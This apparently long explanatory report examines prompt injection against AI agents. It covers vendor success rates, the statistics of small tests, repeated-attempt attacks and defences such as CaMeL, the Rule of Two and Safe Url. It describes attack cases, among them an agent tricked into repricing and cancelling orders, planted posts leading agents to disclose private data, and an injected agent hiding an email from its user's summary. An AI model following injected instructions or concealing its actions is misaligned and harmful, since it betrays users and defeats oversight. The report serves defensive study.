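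GPT-Red also outperformed human testers on OpenAI's copy of a public attack contest, finding a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Anthropic had written in late 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, and the contestants in *The Attacker Moves Second* had beaten a search program. A heavily trained automated attacker may now be better than people, although OpenAI ran this comparison itself.

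In another trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders use GPT-Red, but the trial shows that an attack developed on a close copy of an agent can work on the original.

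### How far OpenAI's success rates have fallen

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks, but this figure covers direct injections, which the user types. For indirect injections, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's tests, about 75 times as high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the next model's safety tests, puts resistance to indirect injection at 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

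Part of this improvement may be specific to GPT-Red, because OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra and to test it. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also tested with an attacker that it had kept out of training. For injection, the best outside check comes from the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per case, its attacks succeeded at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. That is a reduction by a factor of about three, compared with 18 in OpenAI's own test. The two tests measure different things, so these factors are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a gap in this direction if Astra had partly learned to recognise GPT-Red's style.

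A model with a low average failure rate can also fail often in particular settings. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but a simulated message board, where planted posts urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had revised this scenario repeatedly to provoke such behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate, but it could not have been predicted from Sol's 3.77% in the standard test.

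### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, embedding injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. It runs classifiers that scan all untrusted content and adjust the agent's behaviour when they flag a suspected injection. Human testers look for attacks that these measures miss.

In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that the agent encountered succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The original safeguards reduced the rate only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Three other models started at between 12.0% and 13.8%, and the improved safeguards reduced their rates to between 1.9% and 2.4%. The improved safeguards therefore made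 more difference than the choice of model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a different test, which uses 129 web environments that Anthropic kept out of training. They contain attacks from professional testers, placed where the agent is certain to see them, and the attacker gets ten attempts in each environment. A program checks whether an attack achieved its goal. Anthropic ran the test without safeguards and again in "auto mode", its strongest protection, which uses classifiers to scan incoming content and another classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

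| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

These figures are for models with extended thinking, which write out their reasoning before they act. With thinking off, 4.30% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and again none did in auto mode. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 does not show that it is weaker than Opus 4.5, because the two were tested with different attacks and in different environments.

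Published attack success rates for Opus 4.8 with safeguards differ. VentureBeat, using the card Anthropic released with the model in May 2026, reports that 0.5% of attempts succeeded with thinking on and none with it off. The Opus 5 card gives 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,290, in both cases. That card specifies auto mode, so the two cards probably describe different sets of safeguards.

### Uneven progress from one model to the next

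Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5, a model of the same generation. Newer models are not always more resistant. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, succeeded 5.9% of the time in what appears to be the same browser test. The rate for Mythos 5 was 29.7%, about five times as high.

How well a model resists attacks can also depend on the kind of task. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in the browser test, but when the agents operated a computer's graphical interface, attacks succeeded 2.25% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 0.82% against Mythos 5. Turning on extended thinking for Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A company that turned on extended thinking because of the coding results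 would have made its browser agent easier to attack.

OpenAI's results have also worsened at times. VentureBeat found that in OpenAI's test of known attacks through connected apps, resistance fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, although *GPT-Red* reports that each release since GPT-5.3 has been more robust than the one before. OpenAI has since dropped the connected-apps test because recent models score too highly for it to distinguish them.

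The trend at Anthropic nevertheless appears to have continued after July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

### No successes in 129 environments

The Decoder covered the auto-mode result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article explains that the zero success rate holds only with auto mode on. Even with it on, a test of this size can't show whether the problem is solved or attacks still occasionally succeed.

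Let r be the true share of environments in which an attack would succeed, and suppose that Anthropic had drawn its 129 environments independently and at random. The chance of seeing no success at all is then (1 − r)^129. If r is 1%, that chance is about 27%, so more than a quarter of such tests would miss the weakness entirely. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of r at which the chance of a zero falls to 5%:

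(1 − r)^129 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate from zero to about 2.3%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so Anthropic would need about 3,000 environments without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

Counting the 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 environments would give a limit of about 0.23%, but only if attempts in the same environment were independent. The results without safeguards suggest that they are not. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, all in 11 environments, where more than four in ten attempts worked. That many independent successes would have been spread across about 40 environments. Ten attempts in one environment therefore provide much less information than one attempt in each of ten environments.

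The difference between Opus 4.8's one breach and Opus 5's zero in auto mode is also too small to mean much. If the true rate were one in 129, a test of this size would still find no breaches about 37% of the time.

More seriously, attackers do not choose their targets at random. The 2.3% limit applies to environments like the ones Anthropic selected, and an attacker will look for a kind of page or request that the selection lacks. Testing more environments of the same kind would not show how often such an attack succeeds. Anthropic also doesn't say whether its testers rewrote their attacks with auto mode switched on. If the testers developed the attacks against unprotected models, the test was close to a static one for auto mode's classifiers.

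In other respects the test was harsher than ordinary use. Professionals wrote the attacks, the agent always saw them, and the attackers could try repeatedly without risking detection.

The zeros also owe more to auto mode than to the training. Auto mode reduced the number of breached environments from 71 to zero for Mythos 5, which had poor resistance of its own. That result does not show whether the incoming and outgoing checks would fail together against an attacker who targeted both. In another of Anthropic's tests, which used coding tasks and only the scan of incoming content, an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario still broke 4 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5.

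### Developers testing their own products

Anthropic says it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, and it designed the browser test itself. OpenAI also wrote the tests that produced its 3.77% and 0.21% figures. A developer knows its own system best, but it has a product to sell, and it chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and which results to publish.

Anthropic has published unflattering results, including the 29.7% for Mythos 5. VentureBeat argues that the company deserves credit for publishing the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had published nothing comparable at the time. Without a common standard, a company can look worse than its competitors because it used harder tests.

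The ranking of models can even depend on who runs the test. In OpenAI's indirect tests of the three GPT-5.6 models, attacks succeeded least often against Luna, at 2.94%, and most often against Sol, at 3.77%. In Gray Swan's benchmark, as Anthropic reports it, Luna was the easiest of the three to attack and Sol the hardest.

Outside testers can also have a financial interest in the results. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of attacks on agents doing long office tasks, claims the highest success rates against leading models from every provider and claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from high success rates, whereas developers benefit from low ones. Public contests with prizes are a better check because participants earn money for successful attacks. Anthropic ran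 one for a week against Opus 4.8, and in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5.

Buyers also need to know which safeguards were on when a success rate was measured. VentureBeat warns that Anthropic's low rates apply to its own products with their safeguards on, and that a company building an agent directly on the model does not get them. Even in Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used for the browser test, a customer who leaves auto mode off has only the scan of incoming content, and Anthropic gives no browser result for that setting. The browser results also do not include how many legitimate actions auto mode blocked, which matters because, as OpenAI observes about its own models, a system that does less is harder to attack.

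### How low is low enough

Whether a rate is acceptable depends on how often an agent meets an injection. Suppose that an agent reads 100 web pages a day, or 36,500 a year, and that one page in 100,000 contains an injection, as in the scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The agent then meets about 0.37 injections a year. If 3.7% of them succeed, the rate for Opus 5 without safeguards, the user can expect one successful attack in about 74 years.

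For a company with a million such users, the same rate means about 13,500 successful attacks a year. Safeguards that stopped 99% of these would leave 135. Most injections on the open web are probably cruder than those of Anthropic's professional testers, so the true numbers could be much lower. But the calculation assumes that attackers choose their targets at random. A finance director whose assistant can make payments may receive a hundred carefully written emails from one criminal, and she could not estimate her own risk from the average user's rate of one successful attack every 74 years.

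The harm each successful attack does matters as much as how many attacks succeed. A success rate of one in a million might be tolerable if the attack spoils a summary, but not if it empties a company's bank account. Training can make a hijacking less likely, but the damage a hijacked agent does depends on what it is able to do.

The developers take this into account in their advice. OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them, check its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions, such as to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* acknowledges that no detector catches every injection attempt. Google therefore adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to, even when an injection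 gets past the detectors.

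## The view that a deceived agent must be unable to do serious harm

Some developers and researchers assume that injections will sometimes succeed and let an attacker control what the model decides, so they limit the harm those decisions can do. These limits are system-level defences, meaning that ordinary software outside the model enforces them whatever the model has read.

The case for such limits is that a control on an action applies whichever route an attack takes, and there are fewer actions to control than routes. The mail assistant has four routes in, but only its mail tool and its link-opening tool can get a tax return to a stranger. If the user also lets the assistant read a chat service, it has five routes but still only two such tools. A tool can also be guarded with a test that code can apply with the same result every time, such as whether the recipient is in the address book,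 whereas guarding a route requires judging whether a piece of English is honest.

This count can make the defender's position look stronger than it is. Willison, who supports limits of this kind, warns that the ways for a tool to leak data are "almost limitless". Even a tool that loads an image sends a request to a server, and the request can contain stolen text. The ping command that defeated Claude Code's safeguard was a leak of this sort. Developers who try to list every harmful action will miss some, just as filters miss some phrasings. Listing the actions an agent may take and having the software refuse the rest is safer, because if developers forget an action, the agent is blocked from doing something useful, but an attacker can't use the omission to steal data.

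### Sources, sinks and the customer-service worker

OpenAI analyses attacks on ChatGPT in terms of sources and sinks, an approach it takes from traditional security engineering. A source is a place where an attacker can influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is an action that does harm if the attacker controls it, such as sending a file. Every attack needs a path from a source to a sink, so a developer can list both, look for the paths between them and decide where to break each one.

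OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards when a delivery is late or a product breaks. The worker acts for the company but deals with outsiders, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead the worker anyway, so its payment system caps each customer's refunds and other software flags likely phishing emails. If the cap is $50, even the most persuasive liar can get only $50, but a thousand liars would get $50,000, so the company would also need a limit on the total.

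OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position and building those. A password is not enough, because the mail assistant logs in as its user and the mail server treats every message it sends as authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions the agent is allowed to take there.

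### How Safe Url checks a link

Most of the attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. A web address is a convenient way to do this, because when a program opens one, the server receives the whole address and commonly logs it. An attacker can have the agent add private details to the end of a link and then read them in the log. The agent may open the link in the background, for example to load an image, so the user may never notice.

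OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company did not simply draw up a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's site. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

OpenAI's check, called Safe Url, instead tests whether the exact address was already public. OpenAI's crawler, a program that records public web pages as a search engine does, has no access to users' conversations. An address it has recorded is therefore unlikely to contain anything private, and the agent may open it automatically. If there is no match, the software either tells the agent to try another way or shows the user what the link would transmit and asks for confirmation. The same check applies to page visits in Atlas and in ChatGPT's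 Deep Research tool.

Some legitimate links fail the check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a help page, gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. A helpful link might contain "London", which would reveal to the car site where the user lives. Some site owners also ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites. The crawler has no record of those addresses, so ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to them.

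OpenAI claims only that the check stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. In principle, an attacker could still get data out this way by publishing a page for each letter of the alphabet, waiting for the crawler to record them all, and having the agent open them in an order that spells out a password. The check also doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy or cover other sinks. If a planted email tells the mail assistant to attach the tax return to a message, a separate control on the mail tool has to stop it.

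### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can also keep an agent from holding a dangerous combination of powers. Willison calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, retrieve private data and send it to the attacker. If any one is missing, the theft fails. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, and says that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. These fixes suggest that an agent's outgoing channels are easier to control than the untrusted content it reads, although vendors made the fixes only after someone had found the leak.

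A vendor can make such repairs only in a product it has assembled itself. Many users now connect tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for attaching tools to agents, and can assemble the trifecta without noticing. Even a single connector can complete it. GitHub's could read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can file, and could publish what it had read in proposed changes.

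The trifecta describes the theft of data, but the forged resignation letter did its harm without stealing any. The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta based partly on the trifecta, widens the last power to include any change the agent can make. For now, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
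- **C.** It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should at least have its actions approved by a person or some other reliable check. A new session, in which the model starts without the earlier text, can use a different pair. An agent can sometimes change pairs within a session too. For example, it might browse the web and then read internal systems, provided the software permanently cuts off its communication before it reads them.

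The mail assistant, which is similar to a case Meta works through, has all three properties. Its user would lose a different task depending on which property was removed.

| Property removed | How | Task lost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from known senders | Summarising a new customer's question about an invoice | Write from a friend's hijacked account |
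| B | Keep the assistant out of the inbox, calendar and files | Anything that draws on the user's own mail or documents | Misuse the tools, for example to send spam |
| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after approval | Replying to new correspondents unattended | Falsify a summary, or write to a colleague |

A and B are hard to separate in email, because the inbox is private and strangers write to it. An assistant needs access to the inbox to handle mail, and one that ignores strangers is little use to anyone who sells things. Restricting C takes the least away from the assistant's usefulness, but the restriction has to be tight. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule that lets an assistant write freely to people in the user's own organisation. The rule would keep data inside the organisation,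 but an injection could still make the assistant send a coworker a message, apparently from the user, asking them to approve something dangerous.

Meta admits that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as running agents in the background with nobody to approve their actions. It also notes that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

### Two models in place of one

Removing a power for a whole session is crude, because the mail assistant needs both to read strangers' mail and to send messages. It can do both without letting the strangers' text determine what it sends. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the strict principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful effects.

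One way to limit the harm is for the agent to fix its plan before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John. The assistant first commits to two tool calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails John. An injection in a calendar invitation then can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still alter the message, because the assistant writes it after reading the calendar.

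Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a stricter separation. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and stores the results under names. A request to summarise the latest email would go like this:

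1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

An injection in the email may take over the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, which the privileged model never receives. Willison allows an exception for answers that the controller can verify, such as one category from a fixed set. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar restriction to sort invoices. A separate model reads each file and may return only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is counted as an invoice.

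Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake can let untrusted text through to the privileged model. Two years later, researchers found a flaw in the design itself. The privileged model can't read VAR1 but can still act on its contents. If it has the quarantined model find an address in a document and then sends a file to that address, whoever wrote the document can choose who gets the file.

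### How CaMeL runs a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced a system called CaMeL to close the gap. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where every piece of data came from, along with rules about where it may go. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first defence he had seen that claimed to give strong guarantees.

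In the paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model sees this request and a description of the tools, and nothing else. From these it writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. In simplified form:

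```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the notes, and the interpreter labels them with their source. Since other people could have written in the notes, they count as untrusted. The quarantined model then finds the address and the title. The program can require the address to be in the form of an email address, so the model can't return a paragraph of instructions instead. Both answers inherit the notes' label because they came from them. The fourth line fetches the document, whose label can also record who may read it.

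Before running the last line, the interpreter checks it against the mail tool's policy, a short piece of code written in advance. The policy might allow a private document to be sent only to people who already have access to it. If the address is Bob's usual one and he has access, CaMeL sends the message. Otherwise, it can refuse or ask the user.

Suppose that an attacker has edited the notes to give his own address as Bob's. The quarantined model returns the false address, and the program carries on as written. But the policy blocks the message because the attacker isn't permitted to read the document. An instruction in the notes to delete the user's files would also fail, because no line of the program deletes anything. A better attack is to change the document's title in the notes to that of a salary list. The policy would still block the message if Bob may not read the list, but if he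 has access to it, he gets the wrong file.

The policy treats a genuine new address the same way as a forged one. If Bob has changed jobs and only the notes contain his new address, the legitimate request fails the same check and the user has to approve it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must write the policies and keep them up to date, and that users who get too many approval requests may approve everything.

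CaMeL therefore gives two kinds of protection. The program fixes which tools run and in what order, a property called control-flow integrity, and this holds even without any policies. Only the policies protect the data that goes into each tool call. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on CaMeL, stress in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that separating the models does not protect this data.

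### Attack and task results with CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks under a strict policy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but later tests found a substantial loss in performance.

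*SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence of the same name, ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while SecureClaw let through four. But with no attack present, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, and SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

Policies account for part of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a competing system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed 37.5% of them with policies on, about half its rate with policies off. With policies off, some injections succeeded. This can happen when the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the agent takes the account number from the bill. An attacker who alters that number gets the money, even though the program runs exactly as planned.

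Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested both recent and older models. They rebuilt AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent hands work to specialists, such as one for email and one for the calendar. They ran 949 attacked cases for each model. Every agent used CaMeL but had no policies, so the results mainly measure what a fixed program achieves.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL on each agent |
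|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted the attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's choice of attacks rather than to immunity. Stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests. The low rates with CaMeL were measured with the same benchmark attacks, so on their own they would prove little. A better reason for confidence is that the privileged model writes its program without seeing the attacker's text, so rewording that text cannot change the program.

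This reasoning fails where one agent gives instructions to another. Every attack that still succeeded in these tests passed between agents in this way. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of some job applications to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained an injection, and the coordinator had its quarantined model summarise them. Up to this point CaMeL had treated the text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages and treated the whole request as its user's instruction. That agent's privileged model read the injection and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

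The remedy resembles a parameterised query. Peters-Gill and colleagues separated each request one agent sent another into instructions and data, and had the interpreter reject any instruction that depended on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, another set of professional tasks for groups of agents. It reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average over the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Better models seem to be better at writing a program for data they can't see, but the researchers still had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can work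 out the format by looking at the output.

### Attacks and tasks that do not fit the design

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into that request, the privileged model will base its plan on that text. CaMeL also controls the agent's actions but not what the user reads. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The instruction could appear in the agent's summary, and the user might follow it.

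Information can also leak without appearing in any tool call. If a program fetches a harmless page once for every unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the page's access log can learn the number by counting the visits. An error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value reveals one bit each time. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a related weakness in CaMeL, which lets the model try again after an error but starts the new attempt without labels, even though the error message may have depended on untrusted data.

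The design has more trouble with requests whose steps depend on what the agent finds. A user who tells the mail assistant to deal with whatever Anna asked for hasn't said whether that means sending a file, moving a meeting or paying a bill, and the privileged model can't read Anna's message to find out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such cases are rare for an email assistant and expect a sufficiently flexible plan to handle most requests. They are right about a request to answer an email using information from recent messages, since the steps are always to read, search and reply. Anna's message is harder because the program needs a separate branch for everything she might plausibly want, and an attacker who can forge her message can choose among those branches.

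Foerster and colleagues applied this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks again after every click. Theirs had to write a complete program before seeing the screen, with branches for possibilities such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps went unused in any one run. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they worked. Policies are little help here, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, and a fake cookie notice can send the agent down a branch that the program already contains.

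### When to withhold the agent

At its strongest, the argument implies not using an agent at all where a single successful attack would be intolerable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues come close to this view, since they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves that the only way to stay safe is to avoid the trifecta entirely. A hospital that followed this reasoning would refuse an agent that reads outside email and can change prescriptions, even if no attack had succeeded in testing, because the true success rate could still be too high for prescriptions.

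The obvious objection is that this gives up most of what people want agents for. Willison remarked in 2023 that his own rules seemed to have this effect. He had proposed that a model exposed to untrusted content should have no actions that an attacker could abuse, and that if it also handled private data, it should produce no outbound links or images.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose narrower agents. In their safest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could find a customer's last order or direct her to the password settings, and no injection in the shop's data could affect it. But the pattern works badly for an assistant that searches a user's files, because the developer has to foresee every command and the assistant can't make use of the model's skill at approximate searching.

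The reply is persuasive against banning agents altogether, but much less so against withholding one power from one agent. The mail assistant can still summarise, search and draft if it cannot write to strangers without supervision. A finance director can let her assistant read suppliers' emails and prepare the payments, while only she can release the money.

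## Does success grow with the number of attempts?

One argument for limiting an agent's powers is that a low success rate per attempt gives little protection if an attacker who keeps trying nearly always succeeds eventually. If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success on each gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. In published tests, success rates rise with the number of attempts, but more slowly than this calculation predicts, and in a few settings they stay at zero.

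### Success rates after one attempt and after many

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for attacks on that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100. Attacks on rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, succeeded up to 92% of the time.

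These figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to a public contest. Gray Swan kept the attacks that had worked against several models, so even the first attempt uses a text that has worked before. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 charts the results twice, once for indirect injections only and once with direct injections and jailbreaks added, which raised the success rates. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart it used. If it used the second, the rates for indirect injection alone were lower, so the figures are better evidence of how success grows with repeated attempts than of how high it gets.

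For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the effect of repeated attempts depended on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when the agent operated a computer's graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards.

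The rates after 200 attempts are the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios, as it did when it later tested Opus 5 in the same kind of setting, 78.6% is 11 scenarios and 57.1% is eight. In that case, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack by three, which is too few to estimate their effect precisely.

Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had resisted every attack in an earlier version of the computer-use test, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic responded by promising to develop stronger attacks. The rise in attack success from zero to 78.6% in under three months may be due more to stronger attacks than to a weaker model.

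A safeguard can stop many single attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In that earlier test, safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them. The higher rate with safeguards reflects a difference of about one scenario and is probably due to chance, but the safeguards evidently gave no protection against an attacker with 200 tries.

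### The Gray Swan benchmark and Opus 5

Anthropic has since replaced both Opus models. It tested Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a newer Gray Swan benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI). The benchmark builds on a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

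Each of the 41 scenarios gave contestants one place to write, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file, and one harmful action to make the agent take. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the contestant had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. An attack had to pass both checks. By this measure, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

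For the IPI benchmark, Gray Swan and its partners, who included the UK and US government AI institutes and several model developers, ran a contest with 28 new scenarios. These covered irreversible harm such as leaked data, deleted files and unintended payments. The testers then selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across models, or about 40 per scenario. Anthropic reports these success rates:

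| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

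Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards. It reached other developers' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards running. Any such safeguards could only have helped the competitors, but the size of the gap is still uncertain. OpenAI's report on a later model gives Sol's rate in Gray Swan's testing as 27.0% after the same number of attempts.

The benchmark is also a static test. Contestants wrote the attacks before Anthropic released Opus 5, and nobody revised them when they failed, so the rise from 0.2% to 2.0% comes from trying more texts from a fixed list. Anthropic's coding test gave its automated attacker more freedom, including practice on the same scenarios with earlier models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded in 13 of the 40 against Opus 5 without safeguards.

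Schneier (2026) quoted the benchmark results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* and wrote that preventing injection is impossible in general, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". Success grows with repeated attempts, which suggests that developers are closing off most scenarios while a few remain easy to attack.

### Measured rates and the independence formula

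The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the scenario. When applied to the published single-attempt rates, it predicts a higher success rate than the testers found.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10% |
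| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The coding row is for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. For Opus 4.6, the formula would have reached 78.6% after only eight attempts.

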